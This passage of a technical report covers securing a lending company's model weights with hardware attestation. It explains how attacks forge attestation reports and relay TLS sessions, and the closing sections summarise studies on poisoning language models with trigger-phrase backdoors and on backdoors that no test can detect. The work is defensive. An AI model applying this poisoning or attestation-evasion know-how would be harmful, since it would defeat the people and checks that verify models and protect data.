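If the policy required only a genuine TDX processor and a genuine GPU, an attacker with such hardware could get the key for any virtual machine, including one written to copy the weights. The policy therefore has to name the lender's own image. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says the service should refuse the key if the virtual firmware, the number or type of virtual processors, the kernel or the disk image differs from the approved build, or if the GPU is in the wrong mode. The service should also refuse the key to a virtual machine with debugging on.

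Outdated host firmware is harder to deal with because the customer can't update it. On the cloud platform that Li and colleagues used, the attestation quote listed the platform's status as "OutOfDate". Their strict policy rejected the quote, so for the experiments they wrote a second policy that accepted this status but still checked the signature, certificates and debugging setting. A customer in the same position would have to change providers, wait for the update or accept firmware that Intel no longer considers current. Customers would be wise to ask for a sample attestation quote before signing a contract.

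### Updates, failures and keys already released

Almost any update changes the attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* covers updates to host firmware, the hypervisor, drivers and the guest image, and says someone should approve the new values before the key service releases production keys to the updated machines. If the operator updates its firmware without warning, servers that are already running will continue to run, but the next one to restart may not get its key. The contract should therefore require the operator to give advance notice of updates.

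NVIDIA also recommends keeping the old values so that the company can return to the previous guest image if an update fails. Keeping them for a few days is sensible, but the company should then remove them, as it would after a firmware update.

If a check fails, the evidence has expired or the key service is unavailable, the design withholds the key and the model does not start. NVIDIA wants each refusal to include a reason, so that an operator can tell an outage from an altered image, and suggests testing the refusals with a harmless key before using a real one. In an emergency, the operator may restart or replace the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, this does not give the operator access to the key, and if a measured component changes, the key service must refuse to release the key until someone has approved the new measurement.

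Withdrawing a key blocks only later requests for it. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and a server that has already passed holds the decrypted weights in memory. A company that learns of a serious flaw should therefore block the key and shut down the virtual machines that already have it.

### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which applies the design to containers, lists several risks that the design doesn't cover. Attestation shows that the expected software is running, but that software may have a flaw that lets an attacker in through an ordinary request. The operator can still switch the model off or refuse to start it. Storage outside the enclave and network connections between applications need separate protection. For example, a service that reads customer records from an unprotected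 database can give wrong answers if the records have been altered.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds four threats: a malicious image from the model's owner, an application that logs users' questions, a compromised administrator of the verifier or key service, and side channels (clues such as timing that reveal what a program is doing). For the lender, a malicious image would come from an insider.

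NVIDIA's documents differ on physical attacks. The threat model excludes all of them, while Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated ones and claim protection against basic ones, such as a device that reads traffic between the processor and GPU. A customer worried about the operator's technicians should go by the threat model, which is the more cautious document.

### Services that use the design

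Tinfoil offers access to models over the internet. Verma and Drean write that it runs every model inside a hardware enclave. The set-up they tested combines TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode.

Corvex, which rents out GPU servers, announced in a press release that it had "completed and verified" a production deployment on HGX B200 systems, with TDX, encrypted links between the GPUs and attestation of both processor and GPU through Intel Trust Authority (Corvex, 2026). The press release does not name an outside party that verified the deployment. A customer of either company should ask for the reference values and fresh attestation reports from the processor and GPU, and check them with a verifier that the company doesn't control.

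## Deciding how far to trust an attestation report

A customer who checks fresh reports with an independent verifier can still trust the wrong machine, because a report can have a correct signature and false contents. In 2025 and 2026, researchers obtained valid reports for virtual machines that were running altered software. Others showed that a client can check one machine and then send its data to another. If the lender's key service accepted a report in either kind of attack, the attacker would receive the key to the loan model's weights.

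A correct signature proves only that someone used the signing key. To conclude that the machine is trustworthy, the verifier has to assume four things:

- The signing key is secret, so only genuine hardware can use it.
- The processor keeps the host out of the virtual machine and records its launch measurement correctly.
- The host's firmware has no known flaw that the operator has left unfixed.
- The report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

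Researchers have found ways to break all four.

### Attacks through the memory slots

Main memory sits outside the processor, on modules that a technician can remove in minutes. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt what the processor stores there, so someone who reads a module gets only ciphertext. Most attacks in the table use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or interfere with the traffic. Scalable SGX is the version of SGX in Xeon server processors.

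| Attack | Made public | Cost of parts | Memory | Affected | What the researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | DDR4, DDR5 | SEV-SNP | Forged reports |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | Read and changed SGX memory, forged SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Scalable SGX | Took the key that signs reports |
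| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Took signing keys from Intel machines and secret keys from AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Read a TDX virtual machine's memory, forged TDX reports |

BadRAM needed no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that stores its size, and BadRAM changed the stored value to make the module appear larger. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory, and an attacker could use one to change data that the processor protected only at the other. AMD responded with firmware that looks for such duplicates when the server starts.

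De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) got past the latest firmware defences with Battering RAM, an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses later. They also extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to prove its identity during attestation. They didn't need a key to defeat attestation on SEV-SNP. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one started. AMD's security coprocessor then signed a report that described the legitimate image.

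WireTap and TEE.fail only record traffic. Both exploit deterministic encryption, which *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes as a major root cause of such attacks. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address produce the same ciphertext. An attacker can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. If a program is calculating with a secret key, enough repetitions can reveal that key.

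How far to trust an attestation report depends partly on where its signing key is stored. Intel's signing program runs in an SGX enclave, which keeps its data in main memory, so an interposer on the memory bus can expose the key. AMD's security coprocessor keeps its signing key inside the chip. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail still extracted other secret keys from AMD virtual machines with ciphertext hiding switched on. Ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer bypasses that software.

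Reassurances about these attacks can quickly become outdated. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that Battering RAM and WireTap did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. Six days later, AMD published its notice on TEE.fail, an attack that applies to both DDR5 and TDX.

### How a stolen processor key undermines GPU reports

An interposer on main memory cannot reach the signing key fused into an NVIDIA GPU. But SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the keys stolen with TEE.fail to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing.

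The GPU's report doesn't show what kind of virtual machine is using the card, so the customer relies on the processor's quote for that. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge that quote for an ordinary virtual machine and present it with a genuine GPU report. Both signatures would be valid, and the model server would decrypt the weights in memory that the attacker can read and change.

A GPU attestation report adds little protection once someone can forge the processor's quote, so a customer should not count the two as independent evidence.

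### Replaying old memory

TEE.fail can read memory but can't change it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) built an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes, so the memory keeps its old contents. Someone has to visit the server once to install it. An attacker who controls the host's BIOS and hypervisor can then carry out the attack in software. Relying on the researchers' own account, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

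DDRop works because the encryption lacks freshness, which means the processor can't tell whether a block of memory is the latest version. Suppose the processor writes 5 to an address and later writes 9. If the second write never arrives, the old ciphertext remains and decrypts correctly to 5. The authentication codes in TDX's stronger memory mode don't prevent this, because the old block still has its valid code.

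Replaying old weights would help an attacker little, because the weights of a running model don't change. The researchers instead interfered with the records that TDX uses to manage virtual machines. In TDX's default mode, they switched on debugging in a victim's virtual machine, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. The victim's attestation status stayed the same, so the lender's policy of refusing keys to machines with debugging on would not have helped.

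They could also give their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, in both of TDX's memory modes. This is the more serious result for the lender, because its key-release policy depends on the launch measurement. An attacker could write a program that copies the weights, present the measurement the policy expects and receive the key.

SGX on older PC processors did check freshness, but only for about 96 MB of memory. A processor can do this with a counter for each block and a Merkle tree whose root never leaves the chip. Covering more memory takes a tree with more levels, and a read can require a check at every level. If each entry covered eight below it, a tree over 64-byte blocks would need seven levels for 96 MB and twelve for a terabyte. Server TEEs leave out freshness checks so that they can cover large amounts of memory at reasonable speed.

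SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers think no simple software patch is feasible, and that the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP than on TDX.

### Malicious firmware on the host

An operator may not need to open the case. While the server starts, AMD's security coprocessor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which SEV-SNP uses to track who owns each page of memory. The motherboard's firmware configures the chip's internal routes to memory, and the operator can replace that firmware.

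In an attack called Fabricked, which worked every time, researchers at ETH Zurich used malicious firmware that diverted the coprocessor's writes and so kept it from setting up the table. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the hypervisor could then read and change any confidential virtual machine's memory. The researchers also turned on debugging after a machine had passed attestation, and obtained reports that made a malicious image appear trusted.

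AMD accepted the finding because it treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted in its threat model. The researchers reported the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026, with updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

The fix did not end attacks on the table. *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, describes a separate flaw that lets an attacker redirect the coprocessor's reads and writes to a device they control. The coprocessor appears to check what it has written, but the device can return values that pass the check. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 processor. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable but did not test them. The attacker needs control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, plus a device such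 as a graphics card, which a GPU server probably already has.

AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. Owners then have to wait for their server maker to release a BIOS update.

Other flaws let the host attack a virtual machine whose report is accurate. StackWarp lets the host run its own code inside the virtual machine by disturbing a program there. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security used it to recover a private key from a single faulty signature. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw medium severity and issued processor updates in July and October 2025.

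*SKYFALL* describes a way for the host to read data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, although they had changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the program. The same attack would expose the key to the lender's weights whenever the processor was using it.

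All four of these attacks are on AMD processors, but Intel has reported flaws in its own TEE firmware too.

The best defence is to require a minimum firmware version in the key-release policy. AMD processors derive the signing key partly from the firmware version, so a host with old firmware should be unable to sign a report as if it were running newer firmware. Fabricked and Mior falsify the launch measurement but not the firmware version. A verifier that requires at least the patched version should therefore reject an unpatched host, as long as the patch raises the version number in the report.

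### Reports relayed from another machine

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https web addresses, is the usual way to connect securely to a server. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report to show that the encrypted connection ends inside a TEE. Two studies from 2026 found that the client can be wrong about where the connection ends.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a connection from the intended server to a different one. They found that Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a draft internet standard are vulnerable because both replace the usual certificate, which names the server, with attestation evidence. The client learns that some genuine machine is running the right software, but not whose machine it is. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations*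 (2026), the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of "any machine in the world", and TEE.fail provides a way to get such a key.

In a relay attack, the attacker answers the client's connection, passes the client's challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report. The client accepts the report and encrypts its data for the attacker. Developers try to prevent this by including in the report something from the connection, such as the server's public key, as Li and colleagues did in their service.

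Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of doing so:

- the client's random number from the TLS connection
- a separate random number for attestation
- a value that both sides derive early in the connection
- the server's public key
- the attestation number with the derived value
- the attestation number with the public key
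- the attestation number with both of these

They modelled the protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven methods prevented a relay. In all seven, the server sends its report during the handshake that sets up the connection, but none ties the report to the key that later encrypts the client's data.

The attacker still has to obtain a secret from the genuine machine. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, which describes a flaw in a system called Cocos AI, identifies that secret as the temporary private key the server uses for the connection. An interposer could expose the key, but Sardar and colleagues argue that physical access is not necessary, because the server might also generate a predictable key. They point to a flaw that could make some Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success.

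SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. It also treats the two studies as one, although the seven methods come from the study on relays. Sardar and colleagues, who found the flaw, still considered both products vulnerable in a September 2026 draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed.

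Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research broke one way of tying a report to a connection, not the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software and claims that its own design already avoids the flaw. The distinction is fair, since the relayed reports are genuine and describe real machines. It means that a software change can fix the problem, though the flaw can still lead a customer to send a key to an attacker.

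Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting the report after the handshake and tying it to a secret that only the two ends share. The software company Privasys switched to post-handshake attestation in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes holding back the client's sensitive data until the server's current connection key is confirmed to have come from the protected machine. Its tests used processors from the Chinese maker Hygon, so the results may not carry over to TDX or SEV-SNP.

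### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD does not plan to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. It explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop.

Reasonable arguments support this position. Checking freshness across a terabyte of memory would need new hardware and would probably slow memory access. Data centres have guards, locks and cameras. An attacker who breaks into the operator's network might reach thousands of servers, whereas a technician with an interposer has to visit each one. A TEE that stops only remote attackers still removes a large part of the risk.

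DDRop replies that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which employs the technicians who open the racks. It also mentions interposers planted during delivery and governments that compel access to the hardware. Installing an interposer takes only minutes, so it could be done during a single unsupervised repair.

Guarding a data centre helps only if the verifier also checks that the report came from a guarded machine. An attacker can buy a server, extract its signing key in private and use the key to forge reports. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel key would accept those reports, even if the customer's own server is secure.

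The exclusion also affects how severe these attacks appear. Sardar and colleagues list severity scores of 7.5 out of 10 for the relay flaw and 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, probably because the vendors treat them as out of scope, so a missing score doesn't mean an attack is harmless.

Vendors can fairly limit what a chip defends against, as long as buyers know the limit. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article, argues that unclear messaging has led users into mistakes. NVIDIA's conflicting documents on physical attacks are one example of such messaging. The lender should assume that a patched TEE keeps out the operator's remote administrators and anyone who steals their passwords, but not a determined technician. To protect against the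 technician, the lender has to rely on the contract, inspections or using its own building.

### Tying a report to a known machine

Each processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the vendor's certificate. With Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the owner of a group of servers signs a certificate for each identifier. The verifier first checks the report and then looks for a matching certificate from an owner it trusts. A report signed with a key stolen from a machine outside the group fails the second check, because the vendor's certificate links the key to that machine's identifier.

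The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, compares it with several earlier schemes:

| Scheme | Who confirms where the machine belongs | Works with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Its owner | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | A prototype, tested for Arm only in emulation |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | SGX and TDX | Limited to Intel |
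| AMD VLEK | AMD, for cloud providers registered with it | SEV-SNP | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines linked to a TPM | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM quote, and exposure to flaws in TPMs |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority vote | Processors in a shared registry | Costly checks, such as physical inspection, before registration |

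These schemes establish who manages a machine, but not whether its managers are honest. The operator's certificate gives the lender good evidence that the machine is not a server in a thief's home, but no assurance against the operator's own technicians, who work on the certified machines. Proof of Cloud is slightly better because outsiders take part in the inspection, though someone could still install an interposer afterwards.

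Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also reduces the risk of diversion and relay attacks. Sakurai assumes that a server's keys leak only through physical attacks, which Sardar and colleagues dispute. They also report that other engineers have asked how a verifier would get the list of legitimate identifiers. A lender with one cloud provider could ask for the list in its contract, but a member of the public using a chatbot would find it much harder to get.

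Certificates also make it easier to withdraw trust from a single machine. Intel or AMD can revoke a compromised key, but only after someone discovers the theft and reports it, and the vendor may then take time to act. Sakurai's scheme lets the owner publish its own revocation list and exclude a stolen or sold server immediately.

Replacing the keys is a weaker remedy. Processors get new signing keys when their firmware is updated, but the deterministic encryption is part of the hardware, so a thief who still has the machine can install the update and extract the new keys as well.

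### Checks before releasing a key

- **Physical access.** Ask the operator who can open the server, whether they work in pairs, and whether anyone records repairs and memory replacements. If the answers are vague, count the TEE as protection against remote attackers only, and keep the most valuable models on hardware in a room you control.
- **Patch level.** Set minimum versions for the host's firmware and processor updates, and have the key service refuse anything older. For SEV-SNP, the minimum should include the fixes for Fabricked and Mior. The researchers behind StackWarp also advise temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one processor core, for virtual machines with high integrity requirements.
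- **Revocation.** Have the verifier fetch the vendors' current revocation lists and refuse keys if the lists are out of date. Keep a separate list of blocked processor identifiers, and decide in advance who can add to it outside office hours.
- **Proof of location.** Get the identifiers of the rented servers through a separate channel, and reject reports from any other processor. Request the report after the TLS handshake, and also check an ordinary certificate that names the server.
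- **Second evidence.** Look for evidence that a stolen processor key could not forge, such as a quote from the host's own TPM or an outside inspector's record of the machine. The operator may control the TPM too, so the inspector's record is worth more if the operator is the suspected attacker.

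## Recording the training data and the training run

An attestation report describes the machine that will run a model, and a signature on the weights identifies who approved them, but neither shows what data the model was trained on. Suppose the lender pays a contractor to train its loan model on 200,000 past applications. The contractor could leave out half of them, stop training early to save money, or add some applications of his own, and the weight file would look no different. To rule this out, the lender needs a provenance record, which is a signed account of the data, code and machine that produced the weights.

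### Binding a model to its data, code and machine

1. The contractor's server starts from an image that the lender has approved, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A program in the image hashes every input: the dataset, the training code, the settings, the tokenizer and any pretrained model that the training starts from.
3. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It puts all these hashes in an attestation report, and the hardware signs them together with the measurements of the image.
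5. The lender checks the signature and compares each hash with the one it expects.

The program must do the hashing itself, inside the measured image. If the contractor could supply the hashes from outside, they could send the hash of the agreed dataset and train on a different one.

Most models go through several runs. One program might remove duplicate applications, another train the model and a third compress it. Each run gets its own record, and the output hash in one record should match an input hash in the next, so a verifier can trace the model back to the raw data. If one run has no record, the verifier can't tell what happened between the runs before and after it.

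### AICert and Atlas

Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, built AICert to create such a record with a TPM. The company's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes a fixed base image that anyone can audit and that the TPM measures as the machine starts. AICert then downloads the base model and other inputs and adds their hashes to one TPM register. After training, it adds the hashes of the outputs to another. The TPM signs the registers with a key that the cloud provider has verified.

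AICert's checking program compares the software's measurements with known values. It has no known values for the inputs and outputs, so users have to compare their hashes themselves. A user who skips this step has confirmed only that AICert trained some model on some data.

The documentation also tells users to check certain inputs with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest supplier could in principle prepare a clean file for inspection and a poisoned one with the same hash for training.

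Mithril's claim that the certificates contain "irrefutable proof of model provenance" is too strong, because a TPM doesn't keep the host out of the machine's memory. An operator who changed the weights in memory during training would still get a correctly signed record.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, runs each stage of the machine-learning pipeline in a TEE. It is designed for cases where the cloud provider, the model hub and the data supplier may all be dishonest. A program running beside the training job hashes what the job reads and writes, then signs a record with a key generated in the TEE. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. Atlas keeps the records in an append-only log based on Sigstore's.

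The verifier first checks the signatures and compares the hashes with expected values. It then examines the TEE's evidence about the software that ran, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and his co-authors tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. The overhead stayed under 8 per cent, but they describe the tests as preliminary. Atlas did not yet attest GPUs or coordinate several TEEs.

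Intel Labs has also released Atlas CLI, a free command-line tool that writes records in the C2PA format, a standard for tracing the origin of photos and video (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*). TDX attestation is optional, so a signed record from the tool doesn't necessarily come from protected hardware. The announcement warned against using version 0.1.0 in production.

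### PAL\*M and records read in random order

An earlier system, Laminator, ran the whole job inside an SGX enclave on the main processor. This works for small classifiers, but a language model needs a GPU, and its training data may not fit in protected memory. The Pile, a common dataset, takes up more than 800 GB.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, using a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. For a training run, it hashes the model's architecture, dataset, settings, tokenizer and trained weights, adds the GPU's own report, and has the processor sign the result. A regulator or customer can later check the record without seeing the data or the weights, but someone they trust has to supply the expected hashes.

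If the dataset fits in the virtual machine's memory, PAL\*M loads it once and hashes it there, where the host can't change it. Larger datasets stay on disk, which the host controls, and memory mapping brings in each record only when the training program needs it. If PAL\*M hashed the whole file at the start, the host could still change records before the program read them, the same problem as in a model loader.

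PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, so that the order doesn't bias the model. A TPM register would end up with a different value for each order, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with. PAL\*M needs a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program read but not on their order.

Addition has this property. Suppose three records have the hashes 17, 58 and 91, and the program adds them modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

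| Hashes in the order read | Running total modulo 101 |
|---|---|
| 17, 58, 91 | 17, 75, 65 |
| 91, 17, 58 | 91, 7, 65 |
| 91, 17, 40 (the host has replaced 58) | 91, 7, 47 |

The first two runs both end at 65. The third ends at 47, so the verifier knows that something changed.

This toy example is not secure. An attacker who replaces 58 with 40 can also replace 17 with 35, which brings the total back to 65. Even random replacements would succeed about once in 101 attempts.

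PAL\*M multiplies instead of adding, and uses much larger numbers:

dataset hash = h(r₁ || 1) × h(r₂ || 2) × … × h(rₙ || n) mod q

Here r₁ to rₙ are the records, h uses SHA-256 to turn each one into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. To hide a changed record, an attacker would have to find other changes that restore the original product. The method's security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve in practice for primes of this size.

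The number after each record is its position in the dataset. Without it, the host could return record 9 when the program requested record 4, and vice versa, which would change the training order but not the product. With the positions included, the program would hash the text of record 9 together with the number 4, and the product would change.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. A run that stops partway through the data, or reads some records twice, gives a different product even without tampering. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which adds several hashes to each read.

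Dataset publishers usually provide an ordinary hash, not a multiset hash. PAL\*M can compute both and sign a statement that they come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. At the same rate, the full collection would take over nine hours, but this would only need to be done once.

### What PAL\*M costs and what it excludes

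The researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-Mini on about 52,000 instructions with answers, and evaluated all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The baseline was the same TDX machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

The PAL\*M paper reports an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, but it divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, which makes a large overhead look smaller. The last column of the table divides the extra time by the time without PAL\*M instead. For operations that used a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

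| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Reported overhead | Increase over original time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Compressing Llama (no dataset) | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 13% |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60% |
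| Computing statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 74% |

The overhead for the MMLU test is slightly more than 11 per cent, even by the researchers' own method. Training and fine-tuning matter more for a provenance record, and their overhead is small.

Hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation. That is little compared with the 197 to 376 milliseconds that fine-tuning spends on each record, but it is significant for preprocessing, which spends only about 4. A version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47 per cent in one test, but its timing can reveal information about the data, so it suits only public datasets. If the dataset fits in memory, hashing it once adds less than half a per cent even to preprocessing time. Attesting a single answer from a finished model is also slow, because PAL\*M has to hash the whole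 model first.

PAL\*M's threat model excludes side channels, denial of service and physical attacks, including interposers on the memory bus. Its record is a TDX quote, so an attacker with a signing key stolen through TEE.fail could sign a record of a training run that never took place. People may rely on a training record for years, and the key may leak in that time. Entering each record in a public log straight away helps, because it prevents an attacker who gets the key later from backdating a forged record.

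The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model. Tamarin found no attacks that broke their security goals, but the formal model assumes that the hardware works correctly and doesn't cover mistakes in PAL\*M's Python code.

| System | Protection during training | How it hashes the data | GPU in the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
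| AICert | None against the host | Input files, after download | None described | The host can change memory |
| Laminator | SGX enclave | Inside the enclave | No | Unsuited to language models |
| Atlas | TDX | Whole files | Not yet | Files can change between hashing and reading |
| PAL\*M | TDX and a confidential GPU | Each record, as the program reads it | Yes | Tested with one GPU |

Chantasantitam and colleagues identify the gap in Atlas, which matters when the program samples data from an untrusted disk. PAL\*M is the best design of the four for a large dataset on a rented machine. AICert may be enough for a company that trusts its cloud provider and mainly wants to prove to customers which data it used.

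### Checking training on ordinary GPUs

Many companies have GPUs without a confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the heavy arithmetic on such GPUs and uses a TEE on the main processor to check some of it. The system is designed to prove that a company used differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one person.

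The TEE holds the model, generates the noise and applies each update. The GPU calculates how the weights should change, and the TEE repeats a random selection of those calculations. This added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to training time on language tasks. Running everything in the TEE took about eight to nine times as long as ordinary training.

Random checks catch frequent cheating better than rare cheating. If the TEE checked 1 per cent of steps, an attacker who falsified 500 steps would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who falsified 50 would escape about 60 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues found that attacks on fewer than 50 steps gave the attacker little or no benefit. However, they tested attacks meant to make the model more accurate, not attacks that plant a backdoor, which might need fewer steps.

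The GPU and the processor also round numbers differently, so their results don't match exactly even without tampering. The TEE has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide small changes among them. The system therefore caps the running total of the differences it has tolerated.

Cryptographic proofs of training would need no trusted hardware, but they are far slower. Ge and colleagues put the overhead at more than 1,000x for models with only 10 million weights.

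### Poisoned data with a correct hash

A provenance record does not show whether an example was already poisoned when it was hashed. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller write in *Building Trust in AI* that their log makes it "significantly more difficult" to introduce poisoned data, because the system would flag unauthorised modifications. This is true of the insider's relabelled images but not of the poisoned code samples, which nobody modifies after the developer collects them.

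Souly, Rando and colleagues tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

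The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They poisoned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, while the number of poisoned examples mattered much more.

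Reading a sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

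*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that one can. Its backdoor survived three kinds of clean follow-up training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and their scores on standard tests stayed within one point of the clean model's. However, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, more than 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the earlier study.

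An attacker may also want to shift a model's answers for everyone, without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes doing this through text posted in public discussions. The poison made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 per cent. Perhaps poisoning with a hidden trigger lasts better because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo it, but these two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

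### Backdoors that no test can find

If a record can't reveal a backdoor, testing the finished model may not reveal it either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that detecting one this way can be impossible in practice. Its example is also a loan classifier, which a bank has hired an outside company to train. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

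The first of their two main results covers a bank that can submit applications and see the decisions but can't inspect the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Seeing some applications altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

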